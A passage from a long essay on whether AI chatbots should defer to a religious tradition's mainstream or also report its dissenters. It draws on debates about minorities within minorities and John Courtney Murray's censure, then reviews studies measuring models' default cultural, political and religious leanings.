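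A simple calculation shows how quickly a minority opinion could shrink. Suppose that a fifth of what people write on some question supports the minority opinion, and that newcomers normally pick up opinions in the same proportions. If half of the newcomers in each generation learn only from a model that always gives the majority view, the minority's share of the writing falls to a tenth in the next generation, then to a twentieth, and is below 1% after five generations, even though nobody has refuted the opinion. If the model had described both opinions in proportion to their support, the share would have stayed at a fifth.

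Real people are less passive than these newcomers. Narayan's feminism began at home, and a believer who has heard only the majority view can still find it intolerable and work out an objection. Old books survive too, so the decline would probably stop above zero. Only studies of actual users can show whether the decline happens at all.

A model that defers to a tradition's authorities, such as the Vatican, will change its answer as soon as they change theirs, so in one sense it doesn't freeze the tradition. But until then, it keeps believers from hearing arguments that might persuade the authorities to change. Deferring to the historical consensus is the most rigid policy, because no present argument can alter what people believed in the twelfth century.

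Catechisms and school textbooks give simplified, official answers, but their readers could also turn to a parish priest, a relative who disagreed, or library books that contradicted those answers. A few companies' models could replace many of these sources at once, which would give each model unusual influence over disputes within a tradition. That influence is a reason to be careful about favouring the mainstream, but it would also make favouring the dissenters dangerous, so it doesn't settle whether a model should defer.

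### Whose account of the group

Long before chatbots, governments and courts had to decide whose account of a culture to accept. Zucker's *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* describes work on "minorities within minorities", people whom a minority group may itself oppress, such as women, children, gay people and lower castes.

One of the hardest cases comes from India. In 1985 the Supreme Court ordered a lawyer to support Shah Bano, the wife he had divorced after some forty years of marriage. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, a talk from 2001 that shares its title with her best-known essay, describes the outcry among Muslims, who were especially angry that the judges had presumed to interpret Muslim law. The government gave way. In 1986 it passed an act that, in Okin's account, left divorced Muslim women with no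 claim on their husbands after a few months. (A month before Okin spoke, the Supreme Court had softened the act by reading it to require fair provision for the wife's future within those months.)

The government had treated the protesting leaders as the voice of Indian Muslims. But Arif Mohammad Khan, a Muslim minister, had defended the judgment in Parliament, and he resigned over the government's retreat. Okin would require anyone who claims rights for a group to show that its women have had a say, and not only "the elders or the men". In *Susan Okin Responds*, her reply to critics, she puts particular weight on younger women. She argues that an older woman's standing in a patriarchal community depends partly on having raised her children and grandchildren to accept their roles, so she has less reason to want change. Consultation has its own difficulties, however, since Shah Bano herself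 publicly renounced the judgment after Muslim leaders had spoken with her.

Okin's critics thought the danger came from outside pressure rather than from deference. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, warns that a community that outsiders constantly harry or ridicule is "likely to panic, close ranks" and lose the confidence to reform. The Shah Bano affair supports him at least as well as it supports Okin, because judges from outside the community interpreted its law and its leaders then obtained a stricter statute. Parekh also objects to treating women who reject feminism as victims of indoctrination, though he concedes that some are. He mentions several university-educated British women who converted to Islam partly because they preferred its view of women.

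Okin had written that women in a strongly patriarchal minority might be better off if their culture were "to become extinct" or, preferably, to reform itself. She later denied wanting to extinguish any culture and said that she opposed only special rights meant to preserve one. In *Feminism versus Multiculturalism* (2001), the legal scholar Leti Volpp quotes the passage and objects to the comparison behind it, arguing that Americans blame culture when an immigrant husband is violent but blame the man when a white American husband is. A chatbot could easily develop the same habit. If it brings up internal critics unprompted when a user asks about Islam, but not when a user asks about American Protestantism, it implies that only Islam needs correcting.

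Ayelet Shachar, in *The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies* (2000), calls the general problem the "paradox of multicultural vulnerability". A state that gives a minority control over its own family law may make things fairer between that minority and everyone else while leaving the group's weaker members more exposed to its leaders. Shachar criticises the stronger versions of multiculturalism for saying little about who may speak for a group, or about how legal recognition can make a group's identity more rigid. A company that lets official religious bodies decide what its chatbot says about them would face the same paradox, because it would reduce its own power over believers but increase those bodies' power over dissenters.

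Shachar proposes dividing jurisdiction so that neither the state nor the group's leaders hold all of it. A rough equivalent for chatbots would give religious authorities the final say on what their teaching is, but not on whether users also hear from members who dispute it.

The legal scholar Madhavi Sunder comes closest to the freezing argument in *Cultural dissent*. She argues that law, by protecting cultures from dilution, lets their leaders exclude people who want to change them, and so "threatens to freeze cultural groups in the status quo". Her main example is *Boy Scouts of America v. Dale* (2000), in which the United States Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Scouts could expel a gay assistant scoutmaster. The Court had to decide what the Scouts believed. Sunder complains, according to UC Davis' *Law Should Protect Dissent Within Cultural Groups*, that it relied on a 22-year-old memo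 and on briefs from the leadership. Current members and sponsoring organisations had filed briefs in favour of gay membership, but these did not persuade the majority.

The Scouts nevertheless began admitting gay boys in 2014, and in 2015 they ended the national ban on gay adult leaders. The Supreme Court's deference may have delayed these changes by some years, but it did not prevent them. A chatbot has even less power, because it can't expel anyone. Sunder's argument depends on legal force, and she acknowledges that people can cross cultural boundaries far more easily than legal ones.

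Her definition of dissent also needs correcting before a developer uses it. She defines it as a challenge from within that seeks to "modernize, or broaden" the terms of membership, which leaves out every member who thinks the terms have already become too broad. A developer who looked for dissent in her sense would find only reformers, and would amplify much the same people Benard proposed to amplify.

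### A Jesuit under restraint

The Vatican censured the Jesuit John Courtney Murray eleven years before a Church council adopted much of his case, so his career is a good test of the freezing argument. Murray began writing about religious liberty in 1945. *Catholic Constitutionalism from the Americanist Controversy to Dignitatis Humanae* (Su, 2016) describes the official position he faced, which was that the state should ideally profess Catholicism. Where Catholics were a minority, they could accept religious freedom as a practical arrangement, but once they became a majority, they should try to make Catholicism the public religion. This position rested on the principle that error has no rights.

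Murray made two main arguments against it. He accepted that church and state should cooperate, but argued that the form of their cooperation had varied through history, so the Catholic state was one arrangement among several. He also argued that rights belong to people, not to opinions, so a person searching for God has a right not to be coerced, even if the search ends in error. He based much of this on Leo XIII, the pope most closely associated with the position he wanted to change. Leo had revived Pope Gelasius's statement to the emperor in 494 that two powers, priestly and royal, rule the world, and Murray took it as a reason to limit the state.

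Murray's opponents could easily accuse him of importing outside ideas. In 1899 Pope Leo XIII had condemned a set of ideas called "Americanism", after European critics accused American clergy of spreading a "false liberalism". The suspicion had some basis in Murray's case, since Su finds that quarrels with American Protestants after the Second World War drove him to seek a change in doctrine. But his premises were Catholic, and Su concludes that such an argument can gain legitimacy only if it uses a community's own language and resources.

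The Holy Office, which policed doctrine, censured Murray in 1954, according to the Catholic magazine Commonweal. Time's *Man of the City* reports that his order then told him to clear everything he wrote on church and state with Jesuit headquarters in Rome. One long article, already typeset, did not appear until 1993.

Suppose somebody had asked a model about religious liberty in 1955. If it deferred to authorities, it would have followed Pius XII, who told Italian Catholic jurists in December 1953 that error has no right to exist or to spread, but that a state may sometimes tolerate it for the sake of a greater good. The model would have described the teaching accurately, but it would have left Murray out or called him mistaken.

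Deferring to the majority would have produced a different answer, though it is hard to say which, because nobody had polled the world's Catholics. Most American Catholics lived comfortably with the First Amendment. Al Smith, the Catholic governor of New York who ran for president in 1928, protested that he had never heard of papal encyclicals until people asked him about them. A model that deferred to the majority of American Catholics might well have endorsed religious liberty without being able to give a Catholic reason for it.

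A model that simply learned from published text would have had a problem that is harder to notice, because silence imposed by a censor looks the same as agreement in training text. After 1954 Murray's side went quiet in the theological journals, while his opponents were free to carry on. The Holy Office had not announced its censure, and the historian Joseph Komonchak has had to piece the affair together from archives.

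Officials in Rome kept Murray out of the first session of the Second Vatican Council in 1962, but Cardinal Spellman of New York brought him to the second as an expert, and he helped to draft the declaration on religious freedom. As the last session began, Cardinal Ottaviani, who ran the Holy Office, still led a "powerful minority" which held that the state had a duty to worship God as Catholics do (Hudock, 2015). On 7 December 1965 the bishops approved the declaration, *Dignitatis Humanae*, by 2,308 votes to 70, and the Church now taught that every person has a right to religious freedom.

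A model that deferred to authorities would have reversed its answer overnight, and its earlier answers would have prepared no one for the change. It would probably not have stopped the council, since the bishops and their advisers read theology for themselves, and the Holy Office, which could silence a priest, had failed to keep Murray's argument from them. Ordinary Catholics would have lost more, because someone who knew only the official answer of 1955 could not have told whether the Church had developed its tradition in 1965 or abandoned it.

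That dispute is still open. In *The Declaration on Religious Freedom* (1966), Murray writes that the council replaced an older theory of tolerance with a new doctrine more in harmony with the tradition, properly understood. He admits that theologians had not settled how the teaching moved from *Mirari vos*, the 1832 letter in which Gregory XVI attacked liberty of conscience, to the council's declaration. Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre signed the declaration, later denounced it, and founded a traditionalist society that Rome came to treat as schismatic. The philosopher Thomas Pink argues that the council changed only the Church's policy, not its doctrine on coercion.

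### Reforms that stayed rejected

People remember Murray because his view prevailed. The American judge and historian John Noonan collected other reversals in *A Church That Can and Cannot Change* (2005). Medieval churchmen condemned all interest on loans, and later churchmen allowed it. As late as 1866 the Holy Office held that slavery was not in itself contrary to natural law, a position the Church later reversed. These cases are good evidence that official Catholic moral teaching can change a great deal. But because Noonan collected only successful changes, his history can't show how often a proposal that Rome rejects later succeeds.

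Many dissenters never win over their tradition. Leonard Feeney, another American Jesuit of Murray's generation, taught that nobody outside the Catholic Church can be saved. The Jesuits dismissed him in 1949, and Rome excommunicated him in 1953 after he ignored a summons. His dissent was restorationist, and the Church has never accepted it. Reformers have lost too. In 1966 most members of a papal commission recommended that the Church accept contraception, and two years later Paul VI refused. A model that had learned from Murray's victory to present disciplined reformers as the Church's future would have misled Catholic couples who asked it about contraception in 1967. Some Catholics nevertheless argue that a Church which reversed itself on religious liberty can do so on contraception. The priest Brian Harrison wrote a book against that inference, and in *John Courtney Murray* (1991) he questions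 whether Murray was a reliable interpreter of the declaration on religious liberty.

Someone who favors deferring to the mainstream could cite the Murray case for her own side. The Church had a procedure for changing its teaching, and it worked, and other traditions have procedures too. Okin recounts that about a thousand years ago a rabbi named Gershom forbade Jewish men to take more than one wife or to divorce a wife without her consent. Muslims have *ijtihad*, reasoning from the sources to a new ruling. *On the Idea of Islamic Feminism* describes it as the way Muslims have adapted to new circumstances over the centuries, and its author, Bahlul, wants to use it to defend women's rights. Classical jurists, however, reserved *ijtihad* for scholars with a thorough command of Arabic, the Qur'an, the hadith and the law, and a chatbot is neither such a scholar nor a member of the community.

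This objection is strong against a chatbot that issues its own rulings, but much weaker against one that reports what qualified people have argued. A council can only consider proposals that somebody has made and others have heard. And if a chatbot should stay out of a tradition's internal disputes because it isn't a member, it shouldn't repeat only what the tradition's leaders say.

Some members of a tradition would welcome slower change. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents who wanted to preserve a separate way of life withdraw their children from school at 14, two years early. Parekh writes that a culture gives people roots and continuity between generations, and someone who values these may see slow change as a benefit. But people can only choose stability if they know there is an alternative. A believer who hears the dissenters and stays with the old teaching has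 chosen it, and the community's leaders can say so more confidently than if she had never heard them.

### Reporting dissent with its standing

A model can report dissent, along with its standing and its critics, without deferring to the mainstream or campaigning for the dissenters. Under the attribution check, the model already says whose view it is and how widely people hold it. It would also say what office the dissenters hold and whether the authorities have condemned them. In 1955 such an answer would have begun with Pius XII's teaching. It would have added that Murray, a Jesuit theologian, argued for a right to religious freedom on Catholic grounds, and that other American theologians, such as Joseph Fenton and Francis Connell, accused him of contradicting the popes.

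The wording of a question usually shows which mainstream the user has in mind. "What does the Church teach?" is about authorities, "What do Catholics think?" is about living members, and "What has the Church always taught?" is about history. A model can answer the question as worded, then briefly mention the other mainstreams where they differ.

Someone still has to decide which dissenters to include. Razeghi proposes that a scriptural assistant state at the outset which denomination and commentaries it follows, and let the user switch to another denomination's reading or a historical one for comparison. But he would make human authorities responsible for which readings are available. In 1955 those authorities would have included the Holy Office. Ahmad's suggestion that boards of jurists review a chatbot's updates carries a similar risk of excluding dissenters. Under a division like Shachar's,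 a board could correct mistakes about its own school's rulings but could not remove rival schools' readings.

It may work better to check whether recognised opponents have answered a dissenter. Counting supporters is also unreliable, since Murray had few allies in print when the Holy Office censured him. Murray passes this test, and so does Feeney, whose teaching the Holy Office answered in a long letter in 1949. A crank who only publishes on a website does not. The test favours neither reformers nor restorationists, although it will miss any dissenter whom the authorities chose to ignore.

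Answers can still be short. A model could tell the woman who asked about tracking her cycle that the popes permit it for serious reasons, that many Catholics also use contraceptives, against papal teaching, and that Augustine condemned both practices.

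## Surveys and political tests of what models favour by default

Researchers measure a model's values by asking it many standard questions and comparing its answers with people's. Most want to know its default leaning, meaning the values its answers show when the prompt names no person, country or tradition. Critics who call language models liberal or Western usually rely on this kind of evidence.

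### How ten answers become a point on a map

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked people in about 100 countries about religion, family, politics and other topics. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the results into a map with two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners, gender equality and acceptance of gay people. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, authority and the family, to secular values.

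Ten questions determine a country's position. Respondents say how happy they are, whether they trust people, whether more respect for authority would be good, whether they have signed a petition, how important God is in their lives, how proud they are of their nationality, and how far they think homosexuality and abortion can be justified. The other two items are short indices, one of political priorities and one of the qualities people want children to learn.

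In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao, Viberg and colleagues gave these questions to OpenAI's models. A 2024 revision brought the number of models to five, ending with GPT-4o. The prompt opened with "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", followed by the question, its scale and an instruction to reply with a number and no reasons. For all but the oldest model, the researchers also tried nine other openings, with phrases such as "typical person" and "world citizen", and averaged the results.

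To place a model on the map, they subtract the human average from each of its answers and divide by the human standard deviation, which makes four-point and ten-point scales comparable. A statistical method called principal component analysis has already found, from human respondents, two weighted sums of the ten answers that capture much of how people differ. The same weights applied to the model's answers give two scores, PC1 and PC2, and the survey's own formula turns these into coordinates:

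x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A higher x means more emphasis on self-expression, and a higher y means more secular values. The average human respondent is at about (0.38, −0.01). The two coordinates capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so a model and a country can be at the same point on the map even if their answers differ on many questions.

All five models fell on the self-expression side, and self-expression values are close to liberal ones. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was closest to Sweden. The models differed on the traditional-secular axis, which covers religion and authority. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o leaned secular, GPT-4 Turbo leaned traditional, and the other two were near the world average.

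Whether they were "Western" depends on which part of the West one has in mind. For four of the models, Tao and colleagues list the three nearest countries, and the United States is never among them, although an American company made all of the models. (Americans are a good deal more religious than Scandinavians, which puts the United States lower on the map.)

The result is harder to interpret because the model was prompted to answer as an average human being. Accurate answers would have placed GPT-4o near the middle of the map. It landed near Finland instead, and the test can't show whether that reflects values it acquired in training or a mistaken picture of what most people think.

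### Later models on the same map

The Economist put the survey to 25 models in mid-2026 and called its chart "Godless hippies". Most of the models fell in the self-expression half, according to a summary by the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026). GPT-4o and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, almost coincided, while R1 and a later DeepSeek model were far apart on the vertical axis. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, stood by itself on the traditional side. (*Made-in China, Thinking in America*, a 2025 comparison of ten Chinese and ten American models, makes the point about Chinese developers in its title.)

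Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models, most of them small, and could place ten. All ten fell in the self-expression half. Their vertical positions ranged from −1.72 for GPT-4o mini to 3.96 for a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and four were on the traditional side. The evidence therefore supports the description "hippies" much better than "godless".

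### Comparing models with people instead of countries

A country is a poor stand-in for a tradition. Jordan's survey average combines strict Muslims, lax Muslims and Christians, and Catholics live in many countries. Some researchers therefore compare models with social groups rather than countries.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American polls to compare nine early models with 60 groups of Americans. They scored how closely the probabilities a model gave to the options matched the distribution of a group's answers, with 1 as a perfect match. A model that always picks a group's most popular answer scores below 1 because it misses the disagreement within the group.

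Models with only pretraining came closest to the views of moderate, lower-income, Protestant or Catholic Americans. OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to those of liberal, well-educated and well-off Americans. No model was a good match for people who often attend religious services.

But OpenAI's post-trained model text-davinci-003 was further from both liberals and very conservative people than the pretrained model davinci. The score with liberals fell from 0.774 to 0.721, and the score with very conservative people fell more, from 0.772 to 0.661. On most questions text-davinci-003 put nearly all its probability on one option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no real group of Democrats would do. It therefore flattened the opinions of the group it seemed to match. On religion, the same model came closest to conservatives.

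For Europe and for newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the best comparison is by Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. The three researchers, at Ghent University, put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, 20 times each. They took each model's most common answer and compared it with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. On each question, a person's alignment with a model is

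1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of options

and the person's overall score is the average across questions.

Swedes scored about 0.09 higher than Bulgarians. Richer people scored higher than poorer people, graduates higher than people with little schooling, and the non-religious higher than the religious. Muslims had the lowest score of any social group, 0.035 below the average and 0.051 below Protestants. These gaps are small, since 0.035 is less than a fifth of one step on a five-option question. People on farms and in the countryside scored higher than people in big cities, so not all the gaps suggest that the model favours the views of urban liberals.

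Wightman and colleagues suspect that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples produce part of the religious gap, since most models either answer them in favour of equal rights or refuse to answer. How a model uses the scale also affects its alignment. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall alignment, 0.745, and tended to choose the middle option, which is never very far from anyone's answer.

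A person's country predicted their alignment with the models about as well as 15 social characteristics combined, including religion. When the researchers reweighted the samples to give every country a similar social mix, the differences between countries hardly shrank. Being from Bulgaria therefore probably contributes a lot to an Orthodox Bulgarian's distance from the models, and the survey can't show how much of that distance comes from Orthodox teaching.

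### Left, right and even-handed

Political tests usually place models on an American scale from left to right. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, combined four measures, arguing that critics can find fault with any single one. Rozado counted how often each model's text used phrases that Democrats or Republicans favour in Congress, such as "gun violence" and "balanced budget". GPT-4o mini labelled the models' policy recommendations as left, centrist or right, and rated the models' tone towards 290 politicians, judges and journalists. Finally, each model took three popular political quizzes ten times.

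All 20 chat models in the ranking leaned left. Google's Gemma 1.1 2B and an early Grok leaned least, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash leaned most. Models without post-training leaned left more mildly on three of the measures and scored near the centre on the quizzes, perhaps because they often answered incoherently. Rozado concedes that the phrase count may exaggerate the lean, because "health insurance" and "domestic violence" may be more common in everyday English than "fiscal year" and "southern border". The combined index also rescales every measure to the average of the models, so it is better for ranking them than for measuring how far each is from the centre.

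The American divide between left and right corresponds poorly to the divide between reform and restoration in a religion. The US Catholic bishops oppose abortion and defend immigrants, so a model that talked like a Democrat would agree with them on immigration but not on abortion. A model's answers about minimum wages and gun laws don't obviously show whether it would side with Musawah or with a Salafi scholar.

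AI companies' own tests mostly measure whether a model treats two sides alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) in effect applies the symmetry check to American politics. The company sent six models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair taking opposing sides of one topic. One request might be for an essay supporting Democratic health policy and the other for an essay supporting Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies had similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The Claude models ran with standing instructions to be even-handed, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none, so the instructions may explain part of the ranking.

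OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better, for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5's own answers scored about 30% better than those of earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. Angry liberal questions led to more biased answers than angry conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show political bias, partly because few people ask it about politics.

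Each company used its own model as the main grader, and each has a commercial interest in appearing neutral. But Anthropic published a ranking in which two competitors scored slightly higher, checked the grades with GPT-5 and released its prompts. Both tests date from late 2025, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

A model could score 100% for even-handedness and still have the fault that Saba Mahmood described. It might defend both American parties equally well while always treating religion as a private preference, as many people in both parties do.

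### What a forced answer is worth

A questionnaire that makes a model choose produces a result whether or not the choice reflects anything stable. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika et al., 2026) is built entirely from forced choices. Models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 choose between two options at a time, over thousands of pairs, and the dashboard turns their choices into rankings of people, companies, countries, sports and Pokémon. Since the method produces a ranking of Pokémon as readily as one of countries, a ranking alone is no evidence that a preference affects what the model tells users.

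Some survey questions also make little sense for a model, such as whether it is proud of its nationality or has ever signed a petition. The model's answers may imitate what a person would say. Tao and colleagues note that people's answers to such surveys are related to how they behave, but that we can't assume the same of models.

Wording is a further problem. Nguyen and Ahmad kept the ten survey questions fixed and changed the tone of the opening instruction from neutral to friendly or combative. One small model, Mistral 7B, moved 2.4 units across the map, as far as the distance between some countries. Another, Qwen2.5-3B, moved only 0.11. The researchers then calculated a ratio for each model and question:

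noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) ÷ σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the spread of a model's answers when the same prompt runs ten times, σ_prompt is the spread across 30 wordings, and σ_culture is the spread between different models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, meaning that the noise was larger than the differences between models that the test is meant to detect. When asked how far homosexuality can be justified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first in 25 of 29 rewordings, although its answers had a standard deviation of only 1.23 points on a ten-point scale.

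So there is no good reason to believe that a given model's values are closer to Dutch values than to Danish ones. The broader result is more reliable. Every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place was on the self-expression side under the neutral wording, and the friendly and combative wordings moved models further in that direction on average.

Refusals cause another problem, because a researcher who needs a number may be tempted to invent one. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic speakers, refused to answer about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad left both models off the map. As an illustration, they then counted AceGPT's refusal as a middling answer. The resulting position, based partly on a number the model never gave, was nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country close by.

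Leaving refusals out also narrows the comparison between models. In the Ghent survey, Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave no valid answer 20.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Mistral Large. To compare all ten models on the same questions, Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of these were about controversial topics or particular institutions, so the comparison lost some of the questions on which religious and secular people differ most.

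Open-ended tests avoid several of these problems. A model writing an essay or a policy recommendation doesn't have to choose one of five options, and researchers can count a refusal as part of its behaviour instead of as missing data. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly uses scenarios because direct questions about values can trigger responses learned in safety training and hide what a model would otherwise favour.

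Prose replies, however, need a grader. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of replies was even-handed, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes, and they can also disagree about what the task is. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but had not done what the user asked.

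### Answers that leave religion out

A test of political balance can't detect a subject that a model never raises. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) measures such omissions, and comes from the researchers at four religious universities whose work Elder Gong presented in Athens. They put 150 everyday questions to 27 models, once each and without any standing instructions. The questions cover topics such as grief, marriage, addiction, honesty and the meaning of life, and none mentions religion. Most come from real conversations with ChatGPT, and members of faith communities wrote others.

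The standard was deliberately low. An answer got full credit if it mentioned any religion, religious leader, or religious practice, such as prayer or meditation. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers. The average score was 0.084, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion at all. Most models scored close to 0.1, and Grok 4.20 scored well above the rest.

For comparison, 1,125 Americans each rated how far they would expect answers to ten questions to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. Their typical rating was "maybe". People who were more religious expected more of these references, but even non-religious respondents gave moderate ratings.

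The researchers began with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the largest gap between what people expected and what models did. The score of 0.084 therefore describes the questions on which models did worst by this standard, not how often models mention religion when people ask for personal advice. The original 343 were already selective, because the model that sifted the ChatGPT conversations was instructed to keep only questions for which a strong answer would probably involve religion or spirituality.

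Another weakness of the comparison with people is that the survey asked about questions that might come up "in conversation between two ordinary people", so the ratings show what Americans expect from one another. Someone may expect a neighbour to mention God but not want a chatbot to do so. For example, one of the 150 questions is "How old is the universe?", and many believers would be content with the answer "13.8 billion years".

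The paper also shows signs of haste. One of its two examples of an answer without religion, from GPT-5.4, advises the user to consider talking to a "spiritual advisor", which the grading rule should have counted as a mention of religion. Wingate and colleagues also contradict themselves about which topics prompt models to mention religion. In their summary, they write that models mention it more for abstract questions about death and meaning than for grief or marriage, but in their results section they report relatively high scores for grief and low ones for meaning and purpose. The selection of questions may explain this, because abstract questions on which models did mention religion would have shown a smaller gap and so been more likely to be excluded.

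Twenty-seven models from many companies rarely suggest a priest, an imam or a prayer to people in distress. Their default advice is therefore secular, though advice to see a therapist or keep a promise suits conservatives as well as liberals.

### Which conversions models encourage

If models were simply biased against religion, they should encourage people to leave one. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), a group that overlaps with the omission researchers, tested this in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*. They wrote to 20 models as a lifelong member of one religion who now felt drawn to another. They used every ordered pair of 14 affiliations, including atheism and agnosticism, for a total of 182 possible moves. GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its scores on a sample were close to those of six human raters.

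On average across all the models, the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths were favoured most, with models encouraging people to join them more than to leave them. Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics were favoured least. Models tended to support people who wanted to become atheists, but they gave even more support to atheists who wanted to become something else.

If the models leaned secular, we would expect the opposite result for atheism. A liberal leaning fits only some of the results. The Catholic Church ordains only men and forbids contraception, yet all six models that the researchers examined most closely favoured joining it over leaving it. The models' treatment of Jehovah's Witnesses does look like a liberal concern for personal freedom. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user that former members report serious psychological harm from leaving. But a friend with no political leaning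 might say the same. Israelsen and colleagues don't assume that every asymmetry is bias, because religions differ in what they demand and in how readily they accept newcomers.

The models also differ sharply from one another, which the averages don't show. Grok 4.20 favoured moves towards atheism and agnosticism. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured Buddhism, while Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 strongly disfavoured it. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversion of any kind, and the others tended to go along with whatever the user proposed.

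### From a default leaning to a tradition's voice

The surveys don't show that a model whose answers resemble Finland's will give Finnish answers about Islam. A default leaning is how a model answers when nobody has told it whose view to give, and an instruction can change the answer drastically. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a person from Jordan, the distance between its answers and those of real Jordanians fell from 4.10 to 0.36. Even without such an instruction, the leaning can vary by subject, as it did for the early OpenAI model that was liberal in general but conservative about religion.

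A model can also do well on these tests and still misrepresent a tradition. It might score at the exact centre of the cultural map, defend both American parties equally well and mention prayer whenever people expect it, yet present Laleh Bakhtiar's translation of Quran 4:34 as what Muslims have always believed. A questionnaire about happiness, petitions and national pride would not reveal this error.

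A model's default leanings matter most when a believer doesn't mention her religion. If a Muslim woman asks a chatbot only "Do I have to obey my husband?", a model that leans towards self-expression will probably tell her no. If she asks what Hanafi jurists say, the model has to report a body of law, so its leaning influences the answer less. The leaning could still affect whether she hears Firas Shaheen's account of a wife's duties or Shaista Maqbool's much narrower one, since both are Hanafi. A researcher would have to ask the model about Hanafi law to find out.

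## Tests of how models interpret scripture and religious law

Researchers have also tested models on religious material by asking them to add to a scripture, explain a verse or state a ruling. These tests check for imported liberal or Western values more directly than surveys of general values do, because the model has to say what the tradition holds. The main ones concern Christianity or Islam, and several come from organisations that promote a theology or sell a product.

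### Five missing commandments

*Uncovering Theological and Ethical Biases in LLMs* (Elrod, 2024) tested five models from 2023 using a scene from Mel Brooks's film *History of the World, Part I*, in which Moses comes down from Sinai with fifteen commandments and drops the tablet that holds five of them. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Meta's Llama 2 70B and Zephyr 7B, a small open model. Elrod gave each model the text of Exodus 20 and asked for the missing commandments. Each model wrote one set at temperature 0, which makes output as predictable as possible, and another at temperature 1, which allows more variety.

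Eight of the ten sets included instructions to protect the natural world, six to help the poor, and five to be kind to strangers or foreigners. Elrod concluded that the models had a "prevalent progressive bias".

Most of these duties are much older than progressive politics. Two chapters after the Ten Commandments, Exodus forbids the Israelites to oppress a stranger because they were strangers in Egypt, and GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 both repeated that reason. GPT-4 Turbo's order to "open thy hand wide unto thy brother" comes from Deuteronomy in the King James Bible. Care for the earth has less basis in the text, but rabbis long ago drew a general rule against waste from a law about sparing fruit trees during a siege, and Pope Francis devoted an encyclical to the environment in 2015. Elrod likens PaLM 2's commandments to Catholic social teaching and still calls them moderately left-leaning,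 although popes have taught it since *Rerum Novarum*. Seven of the ten sets also had a commandment about lying, gossip or speaking ill of others, which is not a particularly progressive concern.

The prompt probably shaped the results as well. It asked for commandments that would "resonate with your own spiritual and moral principles", so it invited the model's default leaning along with its interpretation of Exodus. It also ruled out anything the Bible already commands. A model that obeyed could not write about idols, adultery, the Sabbath or tithes, and pollution was one of the few large moral subjects left. (The models often disobeyed, which is how the strangers and the poor got in.)

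Some of the content did come from outside the tradition. Llama 2 twice produced a ban on discrimination by race, gender, sexual orientation or religion, in language that Elrod compares to the disclaimer at the end of a job advertisement. A ban on religious discrimination also fits poorly with Exodus 20, which opens by forbidding other gods. Claude 2, writing in God's voice, wrote that all living creatures "too are made in my image". Genesis gives that status to human beings alone, and Jews and Christians have traditionally based human dignity on it. Claude 2 therefore presented a new doctrine as scripture, with nothing to alert a reader who did not know Genesis.

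But that was one sentence in one run, and Elrod acknowledges that taking a single output per setting limits how far the results generalise. Elrod also read the commandments before choosing categories for them. GPT-4 Turbo counts as an outlier on "enlightenment" because of one remark about enlightened minds.

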